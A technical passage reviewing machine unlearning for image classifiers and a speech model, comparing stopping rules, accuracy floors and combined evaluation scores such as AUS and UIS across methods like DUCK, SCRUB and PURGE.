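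Random-data forgetting is closer to a batch of deletion requests from unconnected people, though few model owners would receive requests for a tenth of their data at once. Requests also arrive over time, which Khalil and colleagues simulated by removing a further 10% of CIFAR-100 every ten epochs until half was gone. Their method outperformed the others at every stage. One person's pictures are also rarely a random sample. They may show the same dog or living room, so they resemble each other more than they resemble the rest of the data, without forming a class.

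A single request can even call for either target, depending on what the person wants. Shamsian and colleagues removed one speaker from a small version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. Before unlearning, the model got about 10% of the words wrong in held-out recordings of that speaker and 11% in the general test set. The researchers counted unlearning as successful once the error on the speaker's training recordings reached 75%, reasoning that people may want a system to be unable to transcribe them. OrthoGrad raised the error on the held-out recordings to 98.5% and kept the general error at 14%. Fine-tuning left the speaker's error at 12.5%, so it counted as a failure. Yet a model retrained without this speaker would presumably transcribe them about as well as any other unfamiliar speaker, with an error near 11%. If the speaker had only asked for their recordings to have no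 further influence on the model, fine-tuning would have come much closer to the right result than OrthoGrad.

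## Rules for stopping once unlearn accuracy reaches its target

Most unlearning methods change a model in small steps and have no natural end point. Ordinary training levels off when the loss stops falling, but NegGrad can keep raising the loss on the forget set until the model is useless, so the user must decide when to stop. Jawandhia, Ahuja and colleagues (2026), in *PURGE*, tested gradient ascent on one CIFAR-10 class with a shorter and a longer run. After a few epochs, the model still recognised 52.6% of the test images of that class and classified 97.0% of the retained training images correctly. After more epochs, it recognised none of the class, but accuracy on the retained images had dropped to 93.7%. The range of suitable stopping points can be narrow. When Shi and Wang (2026), in *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning*, used random labels to remove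 a tenth of CIFAR-10, the model had forgotten too little after 15 epochs and too much after 20.

The stopping point also affects any comparison between methods. Cotogni and colleagues removed a random tenth of CIFAR-10 from a model that classified 99.5% of those images and 88.5% of the test set correctly. They ran some methods for a fixed number of epochs and others until unlearn accuracy fell to the original model's test accuracy. Some of the results, in percent:

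| Method | End of the run | Forget set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUCK | at the target, plus two epochs | 87.3 | 87.8 |
| NegGrad | at the target | 87.1 | 79.4 |
| Random labels | at the target | 87.1 | 77.3 |
| Fine-tuning | after 30 epochs | 88.7 | 85.7 |
| SCRUB | after 3 epochs | 82.5 | 78.0 |
| Bad Teacher | after 3 epochs | 92.9 | 86.7 |

Bad Teacher trains the network to imitate a randomly initialised network on the forget set and the original model on the retain set. It kept nearly nine points more test accuracy than SCRUB, but SCRUB's accuracy on the forget set had fallen ten points further. We can't tell from these figures whether SCRUB does more damage or ran for too long. DUCK, NegGrad and random labels are easier to compare because their accuracies on the forget set ended within 0.3 points of one another. Their test accuracies were more than ten points apart.

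### Comparing methods at the same unlearn accuracy

During a run, unlearn accuracy and test accuracy usually fall together, but how much test accuracy is lost for each point of unlearn accuracy depends on the method. Shamsian and colleagues therefore give all methods the same target for unlearn accuracy, so that they can compare test accuracy alone without deciding how many points of forgetting are worth a point of test accuracy. In their CIFAR-10 experiment on random-data forgetting with 5,000 retained images, four methods ended within one point of the 82.0% target. SCAR kept 78.9% test accuracy, OrthoGrad 73.4%, GDR-GMA 71.6% and NegGrad+ 69.3%.

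The ranking holds only at that level, since a method that does little harm at first may do a lot later. The common level therefore has to be close to what a retrained model would score, which is why the target is the original model's test accuracy when forgetting random images and a value near 0% when forgetting a class.

### The rules for DUCK and OrthoGrad

Cotogni and colleagues stop DUCK as follows:

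1. Set a target $a^*$. For a class it is 1%, which allows one point above the ideal of 0%. For random images it is the original model's test accuracy.
2. Train for one epoch, moving forget images towards wrong classes and training on the retain set at the same time.
3. Measure accuracy on the forget set. If it is below $a^*$, go to step 5.
4. If this was the tenth epoch, go to step 5 as well. Otherwise return to step 2.
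5. Multiply the weight of the forget loss by 0.1 for a class or by 0.3 for random images, train for two more epochs to recover lost accuracy, and keep the resulting model.

Write $\theta_t$ for the model after $t$ epochs and $A_F$ for accuracy on the forget set. The first phase ends after

$$T = \min\big(10,\ \min\{t : A_F(\theta_t) < a^*\}\big)$$

epochs, and the final model is $\theta_{T+2}$. The model that passes the check is therefore never the one whose accuracies appear in the results.

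Cotogni and colleagues describe the baselines' stopping rules inconsistently. According to the main text, NegGrad and random labels stop when accuracy on test images of the forgotten class reaches 0%, which is a stricter target than DUCK's and uses a different set of images. According to the supplement, both methods use DUCK's criteria. The results fit the supplement better, because the two methods ended at 0.56% and 0.83% on the class's test images in CIFAR-10, and random-data forgetting has no forgotten class to test. If the baselines did have to reach exactly 0%, they may have needed to run longer, and the rule itself would then have lowered their accuracy on the other classes. The paper also describes no recovery phase for these two baselines, so part of DUCK's lead in the table above may come from step 5.

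Shamsian and colleagues adopted the rule, including the 1% target for a class, but added their half-point tolerance for random images and raised the limit from ten epochs to 30. If a method misses the target, they report its results from the last epoch.

The half-point tolerance makes little difference to the rankings. In the CIFAR-10 experiment above, NegGrad+ lost 12.7 points of test accuracy while its unlearn accuracy fell by 14.7 points, or about 0.9 points per point of forgetting. Stopping half a point early would reduce that loss by about 0.4 points. SCAR loses about 0.2 points per point of forgetting, so stopping early would reduce its loss by 0.1. Both reductions are smaller than the gaps between the four methods in the ranking, which range from 1.8 to 5.6 points.

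### Runs that go far past the target

The rule for random images puts no limit on how far below the target a run may end. It requires only

$$A_F \le a^* + 0.5 .$$

On CIFAR-10, with a target of 82.0% and 5,000 retained images, SCRUB ended with an unlearn accuracy of 40.18%. This meets the stopping condition because it is below the target, but the model misclassified about 2,100 more of the 5,000 forget images than the target implies. Its test accuracy also fell from 82.0% to 38.6%. A method that perturbs the parameters most important to the forget set ended at 11.6%, barely above the 10% expected from random guessing. Judged by their average results, eight of the ten methods met the condition, and four of those eight were more than nine points below the target.

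Cotogni and colleagues produced an even more extreme case when they switched off DUCK's training on the retain set to see what it contributes. On random Tiny-ImageNet images, where the target was 68.1%, the run was a success by the stopping rule alone, even though the model ended at 0.75% accuracy on both the forget set and the test set.

The one-sided condition is the right one for ending a run, because unlearn accuracy can jump over the two-sided range $|A_F - a^*| \le 0.5$ between checks. If unlearn accuracy is 90% at one check and 70% at the next, for example, the run has missed the permitted range and will continue to the epoch limit while the model deteriorates further. A limit on both sides makes sense for judging whether the run succeeded.

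SCRUB's design may partly explain its result. Kurmanji and colleagues designed it to alternate between forgetting and retention because pursuing both at once made the loss oscillate. It ends with several epochs on the retain set alone to repair any damage. Stopping right after a forgetting epoch could skip those repairs, but this is only a possibility, because Shamsian and colleagues don't say where in the cycle they checked. In their speech recognition experiments, SCRUB either failed to unlearn or ruined the model, which suggests its useful range is narrow.

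### Overshoot between checks

Even with a well-behaved method, a run can end with unlearn accuracy below its target, because accuracy is measured only at intervals. If it falls by $d$ points between two checks, the run can end up to $d$ points below the target.

The epoch limit makes it harder to avoid ending below the target. In the CIFAR-100 experiment of Cotogni and colleagues, the original model got 99.6% of the random forget images right, and the target was 77.2%. To close that gap in ten epochs, accuracy has to fall by at least 2.2 points per epoch on average, so a run with one check per epoch will typically end about a point too low. DUCK's final unlearn accuracy was 75.7%, 1.5 points below the target, though the two recovery epochs also affected that figure. With a limit of 30 epochs, an average fall of 0.75 points per epoch would be enough.

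Overshoot can decide which method appears to win. When Shamsian and colleagues removed random ImageNet images from a ResNet-18, OrthoGrad ended with 67.6% test accuracy and GDR-GMA with 67.0%. But GDR-GMA overshot the unlearn accuracy target of 69.8%, ending at 67.4%, while OrthoGrad ended at 70.0%. GDR-GMA lost 2.8 points of test accuracy as its unlearn accuracy fell 11.7 points, or 0.24 points for each point of forgetting. At that rate, stopping 2.6 points earlier would have left its test accuracy 0.6 points higher, equal to OrthoGrad's. The rate may not have been steady, so this doesn't prove a tie, but the different stopping points could account for OrthoGrad's whole lead. On the vision transformer, OrthoGrad leads by 2.8 points at nearly equal unlearn accuracy, so overshoot can't explain that difference.

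Class-wise forgetting can be far more abrupt. On PathMNIST, a collection of microscope images of nine tissue types, Jawandhia and colleagues saw accuracy on a forgotten class fall from 99.8% to 0.0% within one epoch. They therefore also check accuracy during the epoch. When they checked every 50 batches, the run stopped with accuracy on the forgotten class at 7.3%, and accuracy on the retained images was 98.5% instead of 96.8%.

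A run that stops in the middle of an epoch may not have used all of the forget set. The reported CIFAR-10 figures, 70 steps for 1.75 epochs, imply a batch of around 125 images. At that batch size, an epoch over one PathMNIST class, which has about 10,000 training images, would take about 80 batches. A run that stopped after 50 would not have used more than a third of the class. This hardly matters when forgetting a class, since the model loses the whole category at once. With random images, some people's pictures could have had no unlearning at all even though the average accuracy over the forget set is on target.

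Frequent checks also take time. A check needs only the model's predictions, which take roughly a third of the computation of a training step on the same images. One check per epoch on the full forget set is practical, but for a method like NegGrad, ten would take longer than the unlearning itself. Checking a random 500 of 5,000 forget images takes a tenth of the computation, but adds a standard error of about 1.6 points when accuracy is near 82%. A run that stops at the first reading below the target will then tend to stop too early, on a reading that is low by chance.

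### Going back to an earlier model

Kurmanji and colleagues deal with overshoot by letting the run finish and then choosing among saved models. Their procedure, SCRUB with rewinding, first builds a validation set with the same distribution as the forget set. If the forget set holds only images of one class, so does the validation set. They save the model after every epoch. When the run is over, they measure the last model's accuracy on the validation set and return to the saved model whose accuracy on the forget set is closest to that value:

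$$t^* = \arg\min_t \big| A_F(\theta_t) - A_V(\theta_{\text{last}}) \big| ,$$

where $A_V$ is accuracy on the validation set. Their reasoning is that the last model has forgotten as much as it ever will. Anything it still gets right on the validation images must come from the retained data, and a retrained model would have the same ability.

Accuracy on a validation set that resembles the forget set is a better target than overall test accuracy when the forget set is an unusual sample. Golatkar and colleagues' early experiments forgot a hundred images from one class. Overall test accuracy would have been several points off as a target there, and a validation set from the same class would correct for that. Rewinding also treats deviations above and below the target alike. Storing checkpoints is not an obstacle, since a ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters and takes up around 45 megabytes.

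This procedure can fail because its target comes from the unlearned model itself. If the run has damaged the model, the target falls too. In the collapsed SCRUB run on CIFAR-10, unlearn accuracy was 40.2% and test accuracy 38.6%. With that last model as the reference, the target would be about 39%, and the procedure might well choose the ruined model. One can prevent this by also comparing $A_V(\theta_{\text{last}})$ with the original model's accuracy on the same validation images, as long as the forget set is not a whole class.

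Shi and Wang go back along a continuous path. They take the original model $\theta_o$ and a model $\theta_p$ that some other method has unlearned, and connect them with a curve through the space of parameters:

$$\phi(t) = \theta_c + (1-t)^2\,(\theta_o - \theta_c) + t^2\,(\theta_p - \theta_c) , \qquad 0 \le t \le 1 .$$

Training adjusts only $\theta_c$, which bends the curve so that the models along it forget the right images and stay accurate on the others. Accuracy is then measured at $t = 0.75$ and $t = 1$, and interpolation is used to pick the point closest to the targets. Because the curve is continuous, it has no gaps between candidate models, as there are between saved epochs. The method kept its advantage even when the best saved model from each competing method was chosen by the same criteria.

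They add a theoretical argument against any single stopping point. Different forget images are best forgotten after different numbers of epochs, as the experiments of Hayes and colleagues suggested. For $N$ images and $T$ epochs, Shi and Wang calculate that one would need at least

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln\!\big(1 - T^{\,1-N}\big)} \right\rceil$$

different models to have a probability of $1 - \delta$ that every image is forgotten at its best point. With 10 epochs, 100 images and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about $3 \times 10^{99}$. The formula fits a case where each image's best epoch is an independent and evenly spread draw. Real images of the same class tend to be forgotten together, so the true number must be far smaller. And a path doesn't solve the problem, because the owner still has to release one model from it.

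### Recovery epochs and switching forgetting off

DUCK and SCRUB both train on retained data after the forgetting phase, which could restore some of what the model has forgotten. The risk is small when the forgotten data is a whole class, because training on the remaining classes tends to push that class's score down. Cotogni and colleagues measured 0% accuracy on the test images of forgotten classes after the recovery epochs on all three of their datasets.

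When the forget set is a random sample of images, some increase in unlearn accuracy during recovery is legitimate. If recovery makes the model better at recognising dogs in general, the model will also recognise more of the dogs in the forget set. Unlearn accuracy rising faster than test accuracy would suggest that recovery is undoing the forgetting. DUCK showed no sign of this, since its final unlearn accuracy was 0.3 to 0.9 points below test accuracy on all three datasets. The only precaution needed is to measure unlearn accuracy again at the end.

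Shi and Wang combine forgetting and ordinary training in one loss, so they need no separate recovery phase. The loss is the retain-set loss minus $\beta$ times the forget-set loss, and they choose $\beta$ again at every batch. While unlearn accuracy is above its target, $\beta$ is 0.5, or 0.1 if accuracy on the retained images is being harmed more. Once unlearn accuracy reaches the target, $\beta$ becomes zero, which leaves only ordinary training on the retain set. If unlearn accuracy rises above the target again, $\beta$ goes back up. The target is 0% for class-wise forgetting and, for random-data forgetting, the original model's accuracy on a small validation set.

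When the forget set was a random tenth of CIFAR-10, the retrained model classified 89.5% of it correctly. NegGrad+ alone ended at 93.0%, and random labels alone at 95.9%. The method reached 89.7% when it started from the NegGrad+ model and 89.5% when it started from the random-labels model. It doesn't always reach the target, and ended at 96.2% when it started from a gradient-ascent model that had forgotten almost nothing.

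### Whether a class should fall to 0%, 1% or chance

A model retrained without a class scores 0% on that class, so *Is Retain Set All You Need in Machine Unlearning?* sets 0% as SCAR's target when forgetting a class. When forgetting random images, the target is the original model's test accuracy, as in DUCK's rule. SCAR checks once per epoch whether unlearn accuracy has reached the target, up to a preset maximum number of epochs.

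If the target is exactly 0%, one correctly classified image in 5,000 is enough to keep a run going. The extra epochs remove almost nothing more of the class and may harm the others. The target also applies only to the training images. On CIFAR-100, SCAR ended with 2% accuracy on the forgotten class's test images (two of 100). The 1% target used for DUCK and OrthoGrad avoids running extra epochs for the last few images, and the difference from 0% is too small to affect most conclusions.

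Jawandhia and colleagues use a much higher target for PURGE, their own method. It stops when accuracy on the class falls below $100/K$ percent, where $K$ is the number of classes, because this is what random guessing would give. (It also stops if the loss on retained images exceeds a set budget.) The number of forget images that a model may still get right depends heavily on the dataset:

| Dataset | Classes | Training images in one class | Allowed at 1% | Allowed at chance level |
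|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 50 | 500 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 500 | 5 | 5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 500 | 5 | 2.5 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | up to 1,300 | 13 | 1.3 |

Chance level is 10% on CIFAR-10, which is ten times as lenient as a 1% target, and 0.1% on ImageNet, which is ten times as strict. But a retrained model doesn't guess at random among the labels, as the automobiles classified as trucks showed. With only two classes, chance level would be 50%, although a model retrained on the one remaining class would never predict the forgotten one. On CIFAR-10, PURGE ended below chance level but still recognised 84 of the 1,000 test images of the forgotten class (8.4%), while the retrained model in the same comparison recognised none.

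Jawandhia and colleagues defend stopping at chance level with a membership inference attack that compares training images of the forgotten class with test images of the same class. A score of 0.5 means that the attack can't distinguish them, and PURGE scores 0.496. They correctly point out that a model with 0% accuracy on the class can score 0.2 and would then still reveal which images it trained on. But this doesn't justify their stopping rule, because lowering accuracy to 0% made almost no difference to the attack in their own experiments. Gradient ascent scored 0.250 when accuracy on the class was 52.6% and 0.243 when it was 0%. Changing the training objective had a large effect. By their own argument, a retrained model scores exactly 0.5 with 0% accuracy.

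PURGE's objective also pushes unlearn accuracy towards 0%. It trains the model to give each forgotten image the average output that the original model gave on retained images, and that average assigns almost no probability to the forgotten class. The stopping rule ends training before accuracy reaches 0%. This protects the other classes, as the PathMNIST run showed, but a better-controlled approach to 0% would also protect them, without leaving the model able to recognise a twelfth of the forgotten class's images.

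### Stopping without an accuracy target

No single accuracy target, whether 0% or test accuracy, is right for every forget set. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Remaining-Data-Free Machine Unlearning by Suppressing Sample Contribution*, tested forget sets that are part of a larger class. They used CIFAR-20, which groups the classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 broad ones, and removed either the rockets or the pictures of the sea. The retrained model put only 2.7% of the removed rockets in the correct broad class, but 80.9% of the removed sea pictures, presumably because other landscapes in that class resemble them.

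Their method, MU-Mis, uses a signal from inside the network. The *input sensitivity* of a class is the size of the gradient of its logit $f_c$ with respect to the pixels of an image $x$, written $\lVert \nabla_x f_c \rVert$. It measures how strongly small changes to the image affect the score for that class. Training on an image raises the sensitivity of its correct class $c$ well above that of the others. MU-Mis reverses this by lowering

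$$\lVert \nabla_x f_c \rVert^2 - \lVert \nabla_x f_{c'} \rVert^2$$

on the forget images, where $c'$ is a wrong class picked at random each time.

During a run, accuracy on the forget set falls steadily. The sensitivity of the wrong classes first drops and then recovers, and accuracy on the retained images dips and recovers with it. Cheng and colleagues found that accuracy on the retained images was close to the retrained model's when this sensitivity was back at its starting level. If $s_t$ is the sensitivity of the wrong classes after $t$ updates, they stop when it has passed its lowest point and

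$$\frac{s_t}{s_0} > \delta$$

for a chosen threshold $\delta$. The check needs no retained images, no test set and no target accuracy, which makes it usable by someone who has only the model and the images to forget.

MU-Mis ended with an unlearn accuracy of 2.9% for the rockets and 81.0% for the sea, both very close to the retrained model. The person running it still has to choose $\delta$, and a value that suits one task may not suit another. Despite their similar accuracy, the two models behaved differently under a membership inference attack, which labelled 51.6% of the sea pictures as training data when applied to the retrained model but only 1.3% after MU-Mis.

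When Shamsian and colleagues removed a speaker from Whisper, they stopped once the word error on the speaker's training recordings reached 75%. They admit that this number is somewhat arbitrary but argue that the exact value matters little. With OrthoGrad, the error stayed low in the early epochs and rose sharply near the end. It often crossed the range from 60% to 80% within one epoch, so any threshold in that range would have selected nearly the same model.

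The evidence supports this, but the same sudden rise means the threshold has little effect on where the error ends up. OrthoGrad's error on the training recordings ended at 96.2% on average, more than 20 points above the threshold. This is fine if the goal is a system that can't transcribe the speaker at all, but if the goal is to match the error on an unfamiliar speaker, a run could go far past it before the next check.

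The choice of recordings for the check mattered more than the threshold. Shamsian and colleagues also tried a simpler variant of OrthoGrad that removes only the overlap with the average retain gradient. Its error reached 96.7% on the training recordings but averaged 64.3% on new recordings of the same five speakers, with a standard deviation of 35 points. For some speakers, the variant had mostly made the model fail on particular recordings, and the stopping rule could not detect this because it used those same recordings.

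### The rules side by side

"Original test accuracy" in the table means the original model's accuracy on the test set. MCU is Shi and Wang's method, and its rule turns off forgetting but lets the run continue.

| Rule | Quantity | Data used for the check | Target | Tolerance | Frequency | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUCK, class | accuracy | forget set | 0% | 1 point | every epoch | 10 epochs, then 2 of recovery |
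| DUCK, random images | accuracy | forget set | original test accuracy | none | every epoch | 10 epochs, then 2 of recovery |
| OrthoGrad experiments, class | accuracy | forget set | below 1% | none | every epoch | 30 epochs |
| OrthoGrad experiments, random images | accuracy | forget set | original test accuracy | 0.5 points above, no limit below | every epoch | 30 epochs |
| SCAR | accuracy | forget set | 0% for a class, original test accuracy for random images | none | every epoch | preset maximum |
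| SCRUB with rewinding | accuracy | forget set and matching validation set | last model's validation accuracy | closest saved model | every epoch | planned length of the run |
| PURGE | accuracy | forget set | $100/K$ percent | none | every epoch and at intervals within it | 12 to 15 epochs |
| MCU | accuracy | forget set and retain set | 0% for a class, original validation accuracy for random images | none | every batch | planned length of the run |
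| MU-Mis | input sensitivity of wrong classes | forget set | share $\delta$ of the starting value | none | every update | none in the algorithm |
| OrthoGrad experiments, speech | word errors | speaker's training recordings | 75% | no limit above | every epoch | 30 epochs |

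## Keeping accuracy on other data: floors and combined scores

When Shamsian and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove one CIFAR-10 class, unlearn accuracy fell to 0.00%. That met the 1% target, but test accuracy fell from 81.97% to 15.43%. About eight points of that fall are expected, because the model is supposed to get the removed class wrong. Its accuracy on the other nine classes was about 17%, compared with 11% for guessing. The stopping rule could not prevent this because it depends only on the forget set.

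Test accuracy has two different uses in these experiments. In random-data forgetting, the original model's test accuracy is the target for accuracy on the forget set. Test accuracy also measures what the unlearned model can still do, and a *test-accuracy floor* is the lowest value that counts as acceptable. If $\theta_o$ is the original model, $\theta'$ the unlearned one and $c$ the loss that the user will tolerate, the two conditions are

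$$A_F(\theta') \approx A_T(\theta_o) \ \text{(target)}, \qquad A_T(\theta') \ge A_T(\theta_o) - c \ \text{(floor)} .$$

In random-data forgetting, the forgetting target and the accuracy floor start from the same number but apply to different images, so a model can meet one and fail the other. In class-wise forgetting, the target is zero, and the floor applies to test images of the remaining classes.

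Most of the stopping rules in the previous section don't include a floor, meaning a minimum accuracy on the other data. Comparing final test accuracies is enough to rank methods, but anyone deciding whether to release a particular model also needs a floor.

### A budget for the loss on retained images

PURGE is one of the few methods with such a limit. Before unlearning, Jawandhia and colleagues measure the model's average loss $L_0$ on the retain set. They end the run if the average retain loss exceeds $\alpha L_0$ after any epoch, with $\alpha$ between 4 and 5.

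The budget backs up another safeguard, which acts at every step. Let $g_f$ be the gradient of the forgetting loss and $g_r$ the gradient of a loss on retained images. If their inner product is negative, lowering the forgetting loss would raise the other one, so PURGE removes the conflicting part:

$$\tilde g = g_f - \frac{\langle g_f, g_r \rangle}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r .$$

A very small step along $-\tilde g$ leaves the loss on the retained images unchanged. But the actual steps also include momentum, a running average of earlier steps, which PURGE does not correct in this way. The loss can therefore rise gradually, and the budget limits the increase.

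A factor of 5 is a stricter limit when the starting loss $L_0$ is small. An average loss of $L$ means the model typically gives the correct label a probability of $e^{-L}$. If $L_0$ is 0.01, that probability may fall from 99% to 95% before the run ends, but if $L_0$ is 0.5, it may fall from 61% to 8%. The rule suits the models of Jawandhia and colleagues, which classified nearly all their training images correctly, but it would give little protection to an ImageNet model that misclassifies a fifth of its training images.

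A low loss on retained images also doesn't guarantee good test accuracy. When Shamsian and colleagues used DUCK to remove an ImageNet class, the model's accuracy on the 10,000 retained images rose from 79% to 99.9%, but its test accuracy fell from 69.8% to 61.4%. The model had overfitted the small retain set, so a budget based on those images would probably never have stopped the run. And when PURGE does exceed its budget, it returns the model that exceeded it, so the user still has to check the result or go back to an earlier version.

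On CIFAR-10 the safeguards worked better than the published comparison suggests. Jawandhia and colleagues report 84.5% test accuracy for PURGE and 93.5% for SalUn, and they describe the nine-point gap as partly a price for privacy. However, they measured PURGE on the full test set and took the other figures from an earlier paper. In that paper the retrained model has 92.5% test accuracy, more than the 90% possible on the full test set, so the figures must leave out the forgotten class. PURGE got 8.4% of the forgotten class right, so its accuracy on the other nine classes was

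$$\frac{84.5 - 0.1 \times 8.4}{0.9} \approx 93.0\% .$$

That is half a point above the retrained model and half a point below SalUn. A 90% floor applied to the published 84.5% would have rejected a model that had kept its accuracy.

### A constraint on every step

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, treat each step of unlearning as a small optimisation problem. Their method, HAMU, has two versions. If $g_f$ and $g_r$ are now the gradients of the ordinary loss on forget images and on retained images, HAMU-Q chooses the change in parameters $\Delta w$ that solves

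$$\min_{\Delta w}\; g_r \cdot \Delta w \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_f \cdot \Delta w \ge Q, \quad \lVert \Delta w \rVert \le R .$$

Each step of HAMU-Q must raise the loss on the forget images by at least $Q$. Among the steps no longer than $R$ that do this, HAMU-Q takes the one that is best for the retained images. HAMU-U instead requires the loss on the retained images to fall by at least $U$, and raises the loss on the forget images as much as that allows.

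The solution for HAMU-Q depends on the angle between the two gradients. With the default settings, and with both gradients at their maximum length of 1, the thresholds of Chen and colleagues translate into these angles:

- Above 120°, an ordinary training step on the retained images already raises the loss on the forget images enough, so HAMU-Q takes that step.
- Between 30° and 120°, it mixes in some gradient ascent on the forget images.
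- Below 30°, no permitted step can raise the loss on the forget images by $Q$ without also raising it on the retained images, and the run stops.

In general, the run stops when

$$g_r \cdot g_f > \lVert g_r \rVert \sqrt{\lVert g_f \rVert^2 - Q^2 / R^2} .$$

Chen and colleagues use the inner product on the left to measure how hard the unlearning problem is. They tested this measure on CIFAR-10 with forget sets the size of one class, replacing a growing share of the class with images drawn at random from all the data. A share of 0 is class-wise forgetting, and a share of 1 is random-data forgetting. The measured hardness rose almost linearly with the share (correlation 0.99). In class-wise forgetting, both versions raised the loss on the forget images and lowered it on the retained ones. In random-data forgetting, HAMU-Q harmed the retained images and HAMU-U failed to forget. Protecting the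 other data therefore interferes little with forgetting a class, but it can prevent a method from forgetting random images at all.

In a 25-epoch run with half the class replaced, the stopping condition took effect at about the point where the protected quantity began to worsen. It was sometimes slightly late, so Chen and colleagues suggest stopping just before the threshold. The condition covers only the next small step, not the accumulated harm from earlier steps, and it may end a run long before unlearn accuracy reaches its target or well after. A user would still need a target for the forget set and a floor on separate test images.

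### Fixed acceptance criteria

In *Machine Unlearning using Forgetting Neural Networks*, Hatua, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) apply both kinds of condition to the finished model. They accept a model if its accuracy is 95% and a membership inference attack scores between 0.40 and 0.60, where 0.5 is the ideal. Their networks contain layers whose output shrinks over time by a factor of $e^{-t/\tau}$, in imitation of human forgetting. Training repeats a cycle of two learning epochs and four forgetting epochs five times. The researchers check both criteria after every epoch and can stop as soon as a model meets them. They found several such stopping points on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images.

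A network ruined by unlearning cannot pass this test, because its accuracy would be too low. But the 95% threshold is arbitrary and doesn't depend on the model's accuracy before unlearning. On the CIFAR-10 task at the start of this section, even the original model would fail. On handwritten digits, where ordinary networks are right more than 99% of the time, a model could make five times as many errors as before and still pass. The attack criterion is also easy to meet on simple datasets, where models memorise so little that an attack may score close to 0.5 before any unlearning. Some models may also pass by luck, because the band is so wide and there are 30 epochs to choose from.

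### Original or retrained model as the reference

A floor that adapts to the dataset has to refer to either the original model or the retrained one. In random-data forgetting these are often similar, but not always. Cotogni and colleagues removed a tenth of the training images and measured these test accuracies, in percent:

| Dataset | Original | Retrained | Standard deviation of retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
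| CIFAR-10 | 88.5 | 84.1 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.2 | 77.3 | 1.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 68.1 | 63.5 | 2.3 |

A floor two points below the original model's accuracy would reject the average retrained model on two of the three datasets. Losing a tenth of the data seems too small a change to lower accuracy by more than four points, so the original and retrained models may also have been trained differently. Based on the last column, a floor one point below the retrained average would also reject about a third of retrained models on Tiny-ImageNet, if their accuracies follow a normal distribution.

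The retrained model is a bad reference when little training data is left. The CIFAR-10 model retrained on 5,000 images has a test accuracy of 61%, and a floor set at that level would permit a 21-point loss in accuracy.

The choice also depends on what the floor is for. A product owner who wants to know whether users will notice a change should compare with the original model, while a researcher who wants to know what harm the method did should compare with the retrained model. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) uses the retrained model for this reason. If half the pictures of couches are removed, any model trained on the rest will probably be worse at recognising couches, and the unlearning method doesn't cause that part of the loss.

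### Three ways to combine the accuracies

Many papers combine forgetting and remaining accuracy into one number. The most direct is the *average gap* to the retrained model, which Khalil and colleagues and Dolgova and Stich use:

$$\text{Average gap} = \tfrac14 \sum_{m} \big| m(\theta') - m(\theta_R) \big| ,$$

where $m$ runs over accuracy on the forget, retain and test sets and the score of a membership inference attack. Zero is best. All four measures have equal weight, although attack scores often vary much more than test accuracy. In an experiment by Dolgova and Stich, the attack accounts for half of the average gap for fine-tuning. Without the attack, a method called AMUN would move from sixth place to fourth out of seven.

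Cotogni and colleagues proposed the *Adaptive Unlearning Score*, or AUS, which doesn't need a retrained model. With accuracies written as fractions,

$$\mathrm{AUS} = \frac{1 - \big(A_T(\theta_o) - A_T(\theta')\big)}{1 + \Delta}, \qquad \Delta = \begin{cases} A_F(\theta') & \text{for a class,} \\ \lvert A_T(\theta') - A_F(\theta') \rvert & \text{for random images.} \end{cases}$$

In class-wise forgetting, $A_T$ is the accuracy on test images of the remaining classes, and $A_F$ is the accuracy on test images of the forgotten class. A score of 1 means the model has forgotten correctly and kept its test accuracy. Cotogni and colleagues interpret values below 0.5 as a sign of damage. Values above 1 mean test accuracy has improved, either by chance or because the original model was not fully trained.

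AUS has a different scale for each task. Before any unlearning, the CIFAR-10 model scores 0.53 on class forgetting and 0.90 on random-data forgetting, so 0.90 is a fairly good result on the first task but shows no progress on the second. The score of a useless model also varies by dataset. Without its training on retained images, DUCK reduced a Tiny-ImageNet model to 0.75% accuracy on everything, and the model still scored 0.325. A CIFAR-10 model that guessed at random would score only about 0.21, because AUS subtracts the accuracy lost and the original CIFAR-10 model had more to lose. Averaging AUS over tasks or datasets would therefore be misleading.

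The combined score that Shamsian and colleagues use on both tasks is the *Unlearning Impact Score*, or UIS:

$$\mathrm{UIS} = \frac12 \left( \frac{\lvert A_T(\theta_o) - A_T(\theta') \rvert}{A_T(\theta_o)} + \frac{\lvert A_T(\theta_o) - A_F(\theta') \rvert}{A_T(\theta_o)} \right) .$$

A lower UIS is better. When OrthoGrad removed random ImageNet images, test accuracy fell from 69.76% to 67.59% and unlearn accuracy ended at 69.95%. The two fractions are 0.031 and 0.003, and their average is 0.017 (the paper reports 0.016). GDR-GMA lost 2.8 points of test accuracy and ended 2.4 points below the target, for a UIS of 0.037. Unlike the stopping rule, UIS penalises ending below the target as much as ending above it.

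These scores can give conflicting results for the same models. The unpublished values below come from putting the average accuracies of Shamsian and colleagues into the three formulas, for random CIFAR-10 images with all the remaining data available. The average gap here includes only the three accuracies.

| Model | Average gap, points (lower is better) | AUS (higher is better) | UIS (lower is better) |
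|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.2 | 0.874 | 0.088 |
| Retrained | 0 | 1.001 | 0.005 |
| DUCK | 3.8 | 0.997 | 0.002 |
| SCAR | 4.7 | 0.964 | 0.028 |
| OrthoGrad | 7.5 | 0.846 | 0.056 |
| NegGrad+ | 6.2 | 0.875 | 0.087 |
| NegGrad | 15.0 | 0.729 | 0.134 |
| SCRUB | 32.4 | 0.730 | 0.324 |

(For accurate methods the published UIS is somewhat higher, 0.015 for DUCK, probably because errors in opposite directions don't cancel when one scores each run separately.)

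DUCK and SCAR do well on all three scores, but the order of OrthoGrad and NegGrad+ depends on the score. OrthoGrad reached the target unlearn accuracy, at 81.4%, but its test accuracy fell to 73.3%. UIS compares the 81.4% with the original model's 82.0%, which gives almost no error. AUS compares it with the unlearned model's own test accuracy, which gives an eight-point gap between images the model should have forgotten and images it has never seen. That gap matters for privacy because an attacker could use it. NegGrad+ forgot nothing, but it ranks above OrthoGrad on both AUS and the average gap because it did no damage to accuracy on other data.

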